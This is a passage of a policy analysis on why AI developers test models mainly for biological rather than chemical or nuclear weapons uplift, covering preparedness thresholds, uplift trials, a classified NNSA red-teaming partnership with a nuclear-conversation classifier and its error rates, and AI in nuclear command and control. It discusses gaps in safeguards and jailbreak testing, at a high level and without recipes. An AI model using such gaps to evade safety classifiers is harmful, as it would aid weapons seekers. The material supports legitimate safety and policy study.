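The proposal to screen DNA orders was ready long before the AI companies wanted it. In 2006, a government advisory board recommended that officials focus on the point where a digital sequence becomes physical DNA. The larger DNA companies formed a consortium in 2009 to set common screening rules, and the government issued voluntary guidance the following year. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) count three federal actions on screening from 2006 to 2018 and 18 since 2022. They explain the increase with Kingdon's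 three streams: AI and the coronavirus pandemic made the problem more visible, a worked-out solution was available, and both parties and the industry supported it.

Their count includes letters and reports as well as rules, and three of the 18 actions came before ChatGPT, so it is hard to tell whether AI drew attention to screening or screening gave people a reason to talk about AI and biology. Both probably happened. A senator who had just heard Amodei already had a bill to support.

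Nobody brought a comparable proposal to Congress for AI and chemistry. When Rosenzweig told national-security lawyers about the toxic-molecule experiment in 2022, he warned that human controls might fall behind the technology but did not propose a specific control. A shortage of places to intervene cannot explain why chemistry received less attention, because chemistry had more of them than biology. Treaty declarations and export controls already covered some chemicals, and American law restricted ingredients for drugs and explosives.

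If people thought existing controls were enough to manage the chemical problem, the end of CFATS should have worried them. Renewing it would also have met most of Wentzel's tests, since it was concrete and had the support of nearly all of the House and the main chemical industry association. But AI company heads do not appear to have organised a comparable letter asking for its return.

DNA screening had some practical advantages. Relatively few companies make long pieces of DNA to order, and software can compare each order with the genomes of known pathogens. Chemical ingredients come from many sellers and mostly go to buyers with ordinary uses for them, so a new check would produce more false alarms. Screening also applies to the people AI companies worry about, beginners with a chatbot who have to buy materials, while the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) dealt with guards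 and fences at industrial sites.

Congress could similarly require companies that make molecules to order to check what they are making and for whom. It is unclear how well such checks would work, because a known agent can be made from ordinary ingredients and a new one may not be on any list. DNA screening had similar problems, and specialists in companies, universities and government spent almost twenty years working on them. Biology looked more tractable by 2023 partly because of their work.

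## How OpenAI and Anthropic chose which weapons to test for

AI companies mostly decide for themselves which weapons to test their models for. OpenAI and Anthropic have published some of their reasons in safety policies and in the system cards that accompany new models. These documents are the most direct evidence of the companies' motives, though a company can write down a reason long after it made the choice.

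### From four weapons to two at OpenAI

In December 2023 OpenAI (2023) adopted a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, a policy that ties a model's release to how dangerous it is. The company tracked chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons as a single category, alongside cyberattacks, persuasion and models that act on their own. Each category had four risk levels (low, medium, high and critical), and OpenAI promised to release only models rated medium or lower after safeguards. A model would be rated high for CBRN if, for example, it gave enough help for anyone with basic training in a relevant field to create a CBRN threat.

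OpenAI grouped some risks for "operational efficiencies" and to keep the list short. It did not argue that the four weapons were alike, and its examples were both biological. They were an introductory biology course for basic training and, for the worst case, a new pathogen as dangerous as those in the US government's top category. OpenAI said the high level called for drastic action, especially on biological and chemical risks, because their material requirements are "not as onerous". On this point it grouped chemistry with biology, apart from nuclear weapons. Yet its first large uplift trial, a 100-person study published six weeks later, covered only biology.

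In April 2025, the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* separated biological and chemical weapons from nuclear and radiological ones. Biological and chemical weapons together became a "tracked category", for which OpenAI tests models before release against capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which it has said it will add safeguards. Nuclear and radiological weapons became a "research category". OpenAI promised to develop better tests for these and to study how the harm might come about, but it set no thresholds.

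OpenAI defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks a capability if the risk meets five criteria:

- plausible: someone can identify a path by which advanced AI leads to severe harm;
- measurable: tests can closely follow the potential for that harm;
- severe: a plausible scenario ends in severe harm;
- net new: nobody could already cause the outcome at that scale, with that kind of attacker or at that cost, using tools from around 2021;
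- instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it is inevitable because nobody has a feasible remedy.

OpenAI built both explanations into its procedure, since its "severe" criterion concerns scale and its "measurable" criterion concerns tractability. The company also consults academics, independent specialists, the US government and industry bodies when it decides what to track. It says a recent framework from Meta informed its five criteria. Meta had also covered chemical and biological weapons and left out nuclear ones. This looks like the copying that Carpenter found among campaign groups, although the two companies could have reached the same view separately.

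### The three weapons against the five criteria

OpenAI published its conclusions without showing whether each weapon met each criterion. Its decision implies that biological and chemical risk together met all five criteria, and that nuclear risk did not meet at least one. In the table, the judgements that name OpenAI are its own, and the rest are inferences from its criteria and the history of each weapon.

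| Criterion | Biological | Chemical | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes, if AI can make up for missing laboratory skill | Yes, but the attacker would have to do much better than Aum Shinrikyo | Doubtful for a small group; OpenAI cites the physical barriers |
| Measurable | Yes, many tests exist | Yes, though fewer tests exist | In part; OpenAI says full study requires a classified setting |
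| Severe | Yes; OpenAI mentions millions of deaths and ranks biology above chemistry | Only for a very large attack | Yes |
| Net new | Yes, no terrorist group has started a pandemic | For a beginner, yes; for a group with a trained chemist, no | Yes, no terrorist group has built a bomb |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Only if nobody can contain the outbreak | Yes, the harm is immediate | Yes, the harm is immediate |

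Chemical weapons come closest to failing OpenAI's criteria on severity. According to an early tally, fewer than 1,000 victims of the Tokyo subway attack were hospitalized, so the attack probably did not gravely injure thousands. The attack on Halabja killed thousands, but it required an air force. If OpenAI had judged chemical weapons separately from biological ones, it could have argued against tracking them. The joint category may therefore have kept chemical risk from being demoted as nuclear risk was.

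The "net new" criterion gives OpenAI a lot of discretion, because whether a harm is new depends on which attacker it has in mind. A rich sect with a trained chemist released sarin in a subway thirty years ago, but the same attack would be new for one person with a chatbot. Biological risk fits the last criterion least well of the three. An epidemic takes weeks or months to spread, which gives governments time to respond, so it qualifies only if the response would fail.

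Nuclear weapons do well on the three criteria that concern the outcome, so scale of harm cannot explain why OpenAI stopped tracking them. The reason must be plausibility or measurement.

### Why nuclear risk became a research category

OpenAI concluded in a short note that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development "outside a classified context", because of the barriers to building a weapon and the legal controls around them. It said that basic information about weapons design is public, but the knowledge needed to make a working weapon is extensive and classified. A builder would also need specialised equipment and fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains a nuclear explosion.

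The note combines two arguments with different implications. If an attacker cannot get uranium, there is good reason to worry less about a chatbot's advice. Secrecy, however, makes the risk harder to measure without making it smaller. The tractability explanation predicts that a company will stop tracking a danger it cannot measure, and here the company gave that reason in writing.

Secrecy also doesn't fully justify OpenAI's decision not to track nuclear risk. OpenAI's description of the nuclear category includes help with gaining "access to" a nuclear threat as well as help with developing one. OpenAI could have tracked help with gaining access, which the trial at Amazon later tested without secret designs, and left the rest to government.

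Neither argument applies well to radiological weapons, which do not need fissile material or a secret design. Hospitals and factories use radioactive sources every day. OpenAI still moved radiological weapons together with nuclear weapons, and said it would put nuclear research first because nuclear risks are probably much more severe. In this case it prioritized scale over tractability. The Amazon trial, published a year later, found material uplift only for radiological weapons.

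At xAI, existing treaties and controls may have reduced attention to radiological and nuclear risks. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reported expert-level biology and strong chemistry abilities, but the company had not tested the model's radiological or nuclear abilities. It then cited "strong existing nonproliferation and counterproliferation regimes" as a reason to think its models posed a low risk of misuse in general. Such regimes cannot fully explain the missing tests, because xAI tested chemistry even though chemical weapons are also covered by a treaty with inspectors.

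### Biological tests for a joint category

In a footnote to its 2025 framework, OpenAI promises to build safeguards against both biological and chemical weapons, but says it will give priority to biological tests "given the higher potential severity of biological threats relative to chemical ones". It uses the results as indicators for the joint category, so if a model does well enough in biology, OpenAI treats it as having reached the threshold for chemistry as well.

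The footnote is the clearest written support in the record for the scale explanation, since OpenAI compares the two weapons directly and gives severity as its reason. But the company had already been running biological tests for more than a year. Its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), described tracked categories as established areas with "mature evaluations". The mature tests were biological, partly because biosecurity specialists such as Gryphon Scientific had helped make them. So the footnote may have justified an existing practice as much as it started a new one.

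A model reaches OpenAI's lower threshold, called High, if it gives meaningful help to a beginner with basic technical training who wants to create a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches the upper threshold, called Critical, if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process of making a threat without human help. In 2023 that last condition covered any CBRN threat, including chemical ones, but in 2025 OpenAI narrowed it to biological threats.

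The practice had not changed by September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four tests for the Critical level, all of which required the model to predict the results of biology experiments, such as how a mutation changes a protein's function. The model scored below OpenAI's provisional threshold on each. In one test for the High level, the model had to find errors in laboratory procedures that biology PhDs had written from their own work. It got 48% of the questions right, compared with 36% for an expert at the 80th percentile. SecureBio also ran its own biology tests on the model.

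OpenAI has done a good deal of work on the category since 2025, including a survey of 14 outside experts to help set the new thresholds, and all of it made the biological half more precise.

### Anthropic's reasons

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it turned on a stricter set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3. The threshold for these safeguards was whether a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Anthropic wrote in the system card that it focused mainly on the biological risks with the largest consequences, such as pandemics, and relied on partners for chemical, radiological and nuclear risks.

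Anthropic ran no specific tests of its own for chemical risks "in favor of prioritizing biological risks". It had some safeguards against chemical misuse and based its view of the danger on analysis by the British and American government AI institutes. For nuclear and radiological risks, it relied on the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which had been testing its models under a formal partnership since February 2024. Anthropic does not publish the results of those tests.

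The biological testing was far more extensive. The card lists nine kinds of biological test, including an uplift trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, and people who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. The usual measure of uplift is the difference, here 38 percentage points, which is well above the limit of 25 that Raman and colleagues proposed, though the groups were very small. Anthropic instead used the ratio of the scores, which was 2.53, and regarded anything up to 2.8 as acceptable. It judged the result too close to that limit to rule out the danger, and added the safeguards as a precaution.

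Those safeguards were meant for CBRN weapons in general, but the decisive evidence was about biology. In practice, Anthropic therefore did much the same as OpenAI, although it had no footnote making this a rule.

Anthropic's fullest explanation for concentrating on biology is *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?*, a September 2025 post about large language models (LLMs). It gives two reasons. The first is that biological attacks could be more severe, because a virus can spread far beyond its first target while other weapons have more local effects. The second is that the necessary materials are becoming easier to get, since made-to-order DNA is getting cheaper and standard kits and equipment are easy to buy.

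Anthropic's case for testing biology before chemistry also depends mainly on its first reason, scale. Its second reason, access to materials, distinguishes biological weapons from nuclear ones but does little to distinguish them from chemical weapons, because chemical materials were never as hard to get as nuclear materials. OpenAI had made the same point about chemical materials in 2023.

Anthropic published these reasons more than two years after it had hired Gryphon's biologists. By then it had results to cite, and it had also funded an eight-person laboratory trial that found no uplift. The post is better evidence of how the company defended its priorities in 2025 than of why biology came first in 2023. In his Senate testimony, given closer to that date, Amodei stressed both large-scale biological attacks and the company's work with biosecurity experts. The documents do not show how much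 of the company's choice was due to those experts and how much to the argument they made.

### Chemistry's promotion to the name of a threshold

In early February 2026, Anthropic still gave chemical risk a short heading of its own in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, and gave radiological and nuclear risk another. Later that month Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's main safety policy, brought in thresholds for chemical and biological weapons together. Anthropic (2026) revised the higher one in May. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, gives the current definitions:

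- CB-1: the model can significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain known chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage, and to use them.
- CB-2: the model can replace the rare human expertise that is now the main barrier to developing new chemical or biological weapons of that kind.

The new names leave out radiological and nuclear weapons, which gave Anthropic the same grouping OpenAI had chosen ten months earlier. The change seems to have brought more attention to chemical risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the first under the new policy, has a section on "chemical risk evaluations and mitigations". By September the company was doing far more than reading government analyses, and was asking chemistry experts to try to get dangerous help from its models.

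The Mythos 5.1 card shows that Anthropic still tested much less for chemical risks than for biological ones. It ran five kinds of automated test, all of them biological. Five biologists also took part in a two-day exercise on a crop disease, which tested whether generalists using the model could match specialists. For chemistry, Anthropic relied on ratings from a few experts, on a scale from 0 (no better than a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). Two chemistry experts found the model about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it a 0. The median rating from biology experts was 2.

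Ratings that differ so widely among three people are weak evidence about the model. The three may have tried different scenarios, or some may have been better at getting answers out of it. Anthropic could compare such ratings with automated scores in biology, but it had nothing comparable in chemistry.

Because chemical testing depends on human experts, it is also the first testing to be dropped when a company saves effort. Anthropic (2026) says it ran only automated tests on Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, because the model was not at the frontier. If those tests resembled the ones for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic assigned Haiku a joint chemical and biological level without testing its chemistry. The decision was still cautious, since Anthropic treated Haiku as having reached CB-1 and added the matching safeguards.

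Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the model's system card by a regular writer on AI, quotes results from two team exercises with 16 participants each. One was on viruses that infect bacteria, and the other, on rare-earth elements, may have drawn on chemistry. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the model did not reach CB-2, but wanted to know what score would have counted as reaching it. The review covers the tests under the heading "Biological Threats", another case of a joint chemical and biological subject being labelled only as biological.

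### What the law asks for

Lawmakers have continued to group chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons together. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess four specific risks, including CBRN. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, also names all four kinds of weapon.

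OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), to meet these requirements. It describes the risk of enabling chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents. Its threshold for harm, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage from a single incident, is far lower than the one in the company's own policy.

Chemical weapons no longer look like a borderline case when the threshold is 50 deaths instead of thousands. No chemical attack by terrorists has killed 50 people, but Aum's came close, and the attacks on Halabja and Ghouta killed far more. Yet OpenAI still gives priority to biological tests, for the same reason as before, and repeats its reasoning on nuclear weapons almost word for word. The document divides CBRN capability into three tiers, and the upper two describe biological and chemical threats but no nuclear or radiological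 ones.

The definition of severe harm did not determine what OpenAI tested, since a much lower bar led to the same tests. The company could reply that it makes sense to study the worse of two dangers first, even when both are severe enough to qualify. That is reasonable, but it is an argument about how best to use limited effort and no longer about whether chemical weapons are dangerous enough to test for.

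The European code may also allow companies to test mostly for biological weapons, because it lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as one item. A company that does so can say that it has assessed that item. If the code listed each type of weapon separately, a missing chemical or radiological test would be much easier to notice.

### Can a biology test stand in for a chemistry test?

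Outside critics have objected to OpenAI's use of biology tests to decide when to add chemical safeguards, and the rule can be checked against existing results. It is safe when a model does well in biology but would be useless to a chemical attacker, because OpenAI then only adds unneeded safeguards that block some chemistry questions. The danger is a model that fails the biology tests but could already help someone make a nerve agent. Danzig's conclusion about Aum makes this quite possible. If chemical weapons depend more on a recipe and less on practical skill than biological weapons do, a chatbot might become useful to a chemical attacker first.

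The best argument for the substitution is that models tend to improve at many subjects together. A new model that knows much more virology than the last one probably knows more chemistry too. Grok 4, for example, was strong in both.

A model can lack dangerous knowledge of biology and still have dangerous knowledge of chemistry. When Li and colleagues removed dangerous biology from a model, its chemistry score hardly changed. Anyone who used the biology test to judge chemistry risk would have concluded that the model was safe in chemistry too. This was an artificial case, but companies also filter biology out of training data or train models to avoid it, and each such measure makes biology tests a less reliable guide to other risks.

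The trial at Amazon offers a fairer comparison because the same model helped with every weapon. The model gave no material uplift for biological or chemical weapons, so a biology test alone would have led to the right decision about chemistry. But expert-level instruction was far more common in the chemical plans than in the biological ones, so a biology test would have been a very poor guide to how good the chemical plans were. It would also have missed the radiological uplift.

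The substitution is hardest to defend at the lower thresholds, which concern beginners and known weapons. It is easier to defend at the upper thresholds, which concern new weapons, because von Csefalvay's objection to worrying about new nerve agents applies to chemistry but not to biology. A company that can afford only one set of tests for new weapons has good reason to choose biology.

OpenAI has treated its leading models as High in the joint category since July 2025, and Anthropic treats its own as CB-1. Because these lower thresholds already apply to the largest models, an early warning from chemistry tests would change little. Chemistry tests could still check the safeguards. OpenAI promised in a footnote to safeguard against both biological and chemical weapons, but a model that refuses questions about viruses may not refuse questions about nerve agents, so both need testing. OpenAI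 measured how well GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, with a fixed set of attacks on biological, violent and cyber topics. The description of that test does not mention chemistry.

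## The classified tests of AI models for nuclear weapons knowledge

When OpenAI stopped tracking nuclear risk in April 2025, it argued that nobody could fully study the problem outside a classified setting. By then the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that maintains the US nuclear stockpile, had been testing Anthropic's Claude models in a top-secret computing environment for about a year. Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a leading AI model in such an environment, according to Axios' *Exclusive: Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

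NNSA staff began red teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot due to last until February 2025. Anthropic has elsewhere dated the formal partnership to February 2024, so the agreement may have come some weeks before the first tests. Wendin Smith, a senior NNSA official for counterterrorism and counterproliferation, told Axios that testing AI for nuclear and radiological risks was a national security imperative. Anthropic did not disclose what the testers found.

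### A law that makes weapon designs secret from the start

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress rewrote in 1954, covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons and on the production of the material for them. The law calls this Restricted Data, and it is secret from the moment it exists unless the government declassifies it. Most other American secrets become secret when an official classifies them. Lawyers call Restricted Data "born secret", and the government has held that this applies even when a private person works out a design from published physics.

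It is unclear whether the courts would accept that. In 1979 the government obtained an injunction against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, had relied on public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court ruled on the principle.

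American secrecy law is a serious obstacle for an AI company that wants to test a model for nuclear weapons knowledge. The company needs questions, correct answers and people who can grade the model's responses. An answer key good enough for graders to recognise a working weapon design might itself be Restricted Data, even if the staff who wrote it had used only published sources. Experts with security clearances cannot help informally. The Energy Department forbids them to comment on whether published claims about weapons are accurate, because a correction would give away a secret. A well-chosen question could also reveal secret information. American law has no equivalent for biology, so Gryphon Scientific's staff could write their questions about biological attacks in an ordinary office.

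In system cards from early 2025, OpenAI reported nuclear and radiological tests of its models that used only unclassified information. It acknowledged that this limited what it could conclude and said it was exploring work with the Energy Department.

### Building a classifier without exchanging secrets

After a year of testing, the NNSA and Anthropic began to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts text into categories, to spot dangerous conversations. It had to distinguish people who wanted a weapon from nuclear engineering students, patients asking about nuclear medicine and people debating arms control.

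Neither side could hand over what the other would have found most useful. The NNSA had to keep classified information secret, and Anthropic had to protect its users' data. Anthropic describes how they got around this:

1. The NNSA drew up a list of risk indicators, based on its red teaming, that help to separate worrying conversations from harmless ones. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to give the list to Anthropic.
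2. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier. It also took example prompts from the NNSA and generated hundreds of artificial ones, some concerning and some benign.
3. Anthropic ran the artificial prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked them against the correct labels.
4. Anthropic revised the classifier in response, and the two sides repeated the cycle.

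This meant the NNSA did not need to read anybody's conversations with Claude, and Anthropic did not need to know the secrets behind the indicators. Anthropic found the technical work easier than getting a security agency and a private company to work together.

The NNSA's guidance shaped both the classifier and the test, which is a weakness of the method. A high score shows that the classifier does what the NNSA wanted. It is much weaker evidence that the indicators cover what a real weapon maker would ask, and only people with clearances can judge whether they do.

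### Results on artificial and real conversations

Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025. On the artificial prompts, it detected 94.8% of the concerning ones, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) initially reversed the errors, and was corrected to say that the tool had mistaken 5.2% of harmful conversations for benign ones.

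The three figures also show roughly what the test contained. Since every error was a missed concerning prompt, the share of concerning prompts multiplied by 5.2% must equal the 3.8% of labels that were wrong:

share of concerning prompts = 3.8 ÷ 5.2 ≈ 73%

FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300 prompts. If the results cover about 300, the classifier missed about 11 of roughly 220 concerning prompts, and only about 80 prompts were harmless.

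Eighty harmless conversations are too few to establish that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless nuclear conversations would still make no mistakes on 80 of them almost half the time. At that error rate, if 100,000 conversations about nuclear subjects included ten with people who wanted a weapon, the classifier would catch nine or ten of those and wrongly flag about 1,000 others, so around 99% of its alarms would be false.

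The classifier wrongly flagged some conversations when Anthropic tried it on a percentage of real Claude traffic. These conversations were only about recent events in the Middle East, probably the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Anthropic added a second step, hierarchical summarization, which reviews several flagged conversations together. With this extra context, the system correctly classified them as discussion of the news.

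Anthropic concluded that the classifier worked well on real traffic, but it published no detection or error rates for that traffic. Its example of a correct alarm involved red teamers on its own staff, who were sending Claude deliberately worrying prompts and did not know about the classifier. That is a fair blind test, but the announcement does not describe anyone who was actually trying to build a bomb.

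### Does a chatbot matter if the attacker has no uranium?

The main reason to doubt that these tests are needed is that a chatbot cannot supply the material for a bomb. Libya is the best example of how hard that material is to produce. In the early 2000s, the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold Libya enrichment equipment and gave it documents for a nuclear weapon design. Libya had far more help than a chatbot could offer, as well as a government's money, but it gave up its programme in December 2003 without producing the material for a bomb.

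An American experiment from the 1960s also suggests that design information may have been a weak barrier long before AI. The Lawrence Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists with no access to nuclear secrets to design a weapon from public sources. By 1967, within about three years of starting, they had a design that the laboratory considered credible.

But the physicists had doctorates and worked on the problem for years. A model that could replace that training would matter to a group without it. The physicists also produced only a design and did not build a weapon. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995, after interviewing American weapon designers, that much of the skill involved is tacit and passes from person to person. If they are right, a chatbot would help less than the Livermore result suggests. Sundaram doubts a chatbot's value to a would-be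 biological attacker for the same reason.

The argument about material applies most strongly to terrorists who start with nothing. It is weaker for a group that has stolen or bought the material, since knowledge is then much of what the group still lacks. Matthew Bunn and Anthony Wier, then both at Harvard, argued in 2006 that a capable and well-organised group with enough highly enriched uranium could plausibly make a crude bomb. The argument is also weaker for states. Governments that want a bomb have to learn how to produce the material, and AI might help their engineers with ordinary problems along the way. Such help would be hard to detect because so much of it would look like normal industrial work.

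A terrorist group's chance of building a nuclear bomb is roughly its chance of getting the material multiplied by its chance of making a weapon with it. If, to use invented figures, the first is 1 in 10,000 a year and the second is 20%, the chance of a bomb is 1 in 50,000 a year. If AI raised the second figure to 40%, the risk would double to 1 in 25,000 a year. For a bomb that would kill 100,000 people, that increase adds two expected deaths a year. So the sceptics can be right that the risk is small even if the NNSA is right that AI could make it considerably worse.

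Anthropic makes a similar argument. It calls nuclear conversations "rare but high-stakes", and a classifier costs little compared with guarding uranium. However, a classifier on Claude has no effect on models that people can download and run themselves, and a government with a secret weapons programme would presumably prefer one of those.

The unpublished test results might settle part of the dispute, since NNSA staff know what a useful answer would look like. They could have found that Claude's answers contained nothing beyond the textbooks, or that the answers combined public facts in a way that worried them. The decision to build a classifier would make sense either way, so it is poor evidence of what they found.

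### Other developers, and the break with the government in 2026

Anthropic offered its approach to other companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and hoped that they would set up similar arrangements with the NNSA. A spokesperson told FedScoop that others could easily implement the tool. No other developer seems to have announced doing so.

In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to provide its models to the national laboratories, including the three that design and maintain American nuclear weapons. The agreement covered work on nuclear security, with advice from OpenAI researchers with security clearances. Three months later OpenAI stopped tracking nuclear risk. This is some evidence against the expert-community explanation, because contact with nuclear experts did not lead to more public testing. But the laboratories were mainly customers, and OpenAI may have learned from them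 how little it could test in public.

Anthropic was also a supplier to the government, so it had a commercial reason to get its models into top-secret networks, besides its concern about proliferation. It has listed the classifier among its past projects with the Energy Department, along with the introduction of Claude at Lawrence Livermore. In 2024, when AI companies were competing for government contracts, Axios described the nuclear tests as opening the way to similar partnerships with other agencies.

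That relationship broke down in February 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude without restrictions. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, with six months to phase it out. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) cited an NNSA spokesperson who said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all uses of the company's technology. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that by September the Pentagon expected to finish moving its classified AI work off Anthropic within weeks. Neither report makes clear whether the nuclear tests continued.

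Some classified cooperation survived. Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic and federal agencies had recently worked together to look for security flaws. The same month, Trump signed an executive order letting developers volunteer their most advanced models for government vetting for up to a month before release. The National Security Agency, a spy agency unrelated to the NNSA, has a key role in that programme. DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that the agency's deputy director would not say which companies take part. If the government is still testing models for nuclear knowledge, the public may not learn of it.

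### Why secret work leaves so little trace

Two years of cooperation between a leading AI company and the NNSA, the main American nuclear weapons agency, produced a few announcements, one description of a method and some press coverage. No outsider can run the NNSA's tests on another model. A biologist who writes a good benchmark can publish it for other researchers to cite and companies to use, while a nuclear specialist who does equally good work for the NNSA may be unable to show it to a future employer who lacks a clearance. Students who want to work on AI and weapons can also find open problems, data and supervisors much more easily in biology than in nuclear weapons.

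Public documents can therefore make the work on nuclear risk look smaller than it was. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, has sections on four categories of catastrophic risk. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, and none covers nuclear weapons.

The effort may have been small despite its secrecy. The NNSA has not said how many people worked on the tests, and a few people could have red teamed two models part-time. The public record establishes only a minimum of one pilot, one classifier and a few hundred artificial prompts. That is more than Anthropic had done on chemical weapons by the time it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

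The partnership fits the tractability explanation fairly well, since Anthropic's nuclear work grew once the government gave the company access, and went from testing to a working tool in about 16 months. It also fits the expert-community explanation, because that access came through NNSA specialists. The two explanations are hard to separate for nuclear weapons because, by law, the same people hold both the expertise and the right to use it.

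## The separate debate on AI in nuclear command and control

Nuclear specialists wrote publicly about AI for years before the NNSA began testing chatbots in secret. They mostly asked whether AI could make a nuclear-armed state more likely to use its weapons, and few asked whether it could teach someone to build a bomb. Much of this debate concerns nuclear command and control, meaning the people, procedures and systems through which states watch over their nuclear weapons, order their use and launch them.

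### How AI could make nuclear war more likely

Deterrence works only if a state expects some of its enemy's weapons to survive an attack and strike back. For this reason nuclear powers keep missiles on submarines, and some also keep them on mobile launchers. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018), a RAND study, considered what would happen if AI could find these missiles by combining images and other data. An attacker might then hope to destroy them all at once, and a state that feared such an attack might use its weapons in a crisis before it lost them.

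A government cannot easily find out how good its rival's AI is, so it may build more weapons, or prepare to launch at the first warning, in response to an ability its rival does not have. RAND's calculations suggest that finding a mobile missile launcher is not enough to destroy it, because it can drive away while the weapon is in flight. An attacker would need several warheads from distant missiles to be sure of hitting one launcher, but only one or two from cruise missiles fired nearby. Governments could therefore agree not to station cruise missiles close to each other's launchers, which inspectors could check much more easily than software.

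AI could also help to detect an attack. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Better software might prevent such errors. But automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgement, might make it harder for an officer to overrule a system that had always been right before. The software would have no data from a real nuclear exchange to learn from, and an enemy could try to deceive it. Geist and Lohn imagine an attacker that believes it has found a pattern of launches the system would classify as harmless.

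Leaders might also ask an AI system for advice. Geist and Lohn expected that once a program could beat people at wargames, commanders would trust its suggestions at least as much as human advisers'. Some of the experts they consulted could not imagine anyone letting a computer influence a decision about nuclear war, but others could, and the difference seemed to be generational.

AI can affect a nuclear crisis even if it is not connected to nuclear weapons. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), warns that AI in conventional forces may leave leaders less time to decide, and that advice they cannot examine may bias them towards acting. A rule that a human must order every launch would not remove this danger, because a president could still give the order after ten minutes with a list of options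 that software had written.

Some specialists, whom Geist and Lohn call "Complacents", are less worried because they think the data are too poor and the problems too complex for AI to change much. Geist and Lohn also list possible benefits, such as more reliable warning and better checks on compliance with arms control treaties. The experts agreed that the most dangerous time would be just after a new ability arrived, before people had learned its limits.

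### From expert workshops to a UN vote

Geist and Lohn based their study on three workshops that RAND held in May and June 2017. SIPRI then ran a two-year project with workshops in Europe, East Asia, South Asia and the United States. The first of its three regional volumes, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2019), collected the views of 14 experts from Europe and North America. In its final report in 2020, SIPRI criticized nuclear-armed states for not being open about the role of AI in their nuclear forces and warned them against adopting AI too early.

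Governments responded mainly with promises to keep humans in control. The United States, Britain and France made one in 2022. On 16 November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). An American official told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before. The single-sentence statement covered the final decision but did not mention the software that might warn or advise a leader beforehand, and it gave neither side a way to check on the other.

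A year later a group of states without nuclear weapons, including Austria, Mexico and Kazakhstan, asked the United Nations to go further. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands human control and oversight of the whole command system, including any AI in it. It also urges nuclear states to publish policies explaining how they will ensure this. It cites concerns about shorter response times, automation bias and "hallucinations", the false statements that AI systems sometimes produce.

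The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026), the United States and Russia voted against it, and no nuclear-armed state voted for it. China therefore did not support a text that quoted its joint statement with the United States.

Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states that have said in some form that humans will stay in control, so the vote does not mean that these governments want computers to launch missiles. They probably objected to other countries setting the terms. On the same day the Assembly voted 167 to 5 for a broader resolution on military AI, which mainly arranged further talks. The United States opposed that one too. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes an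 American objection that it could lead to "centralized control over a critical technology".

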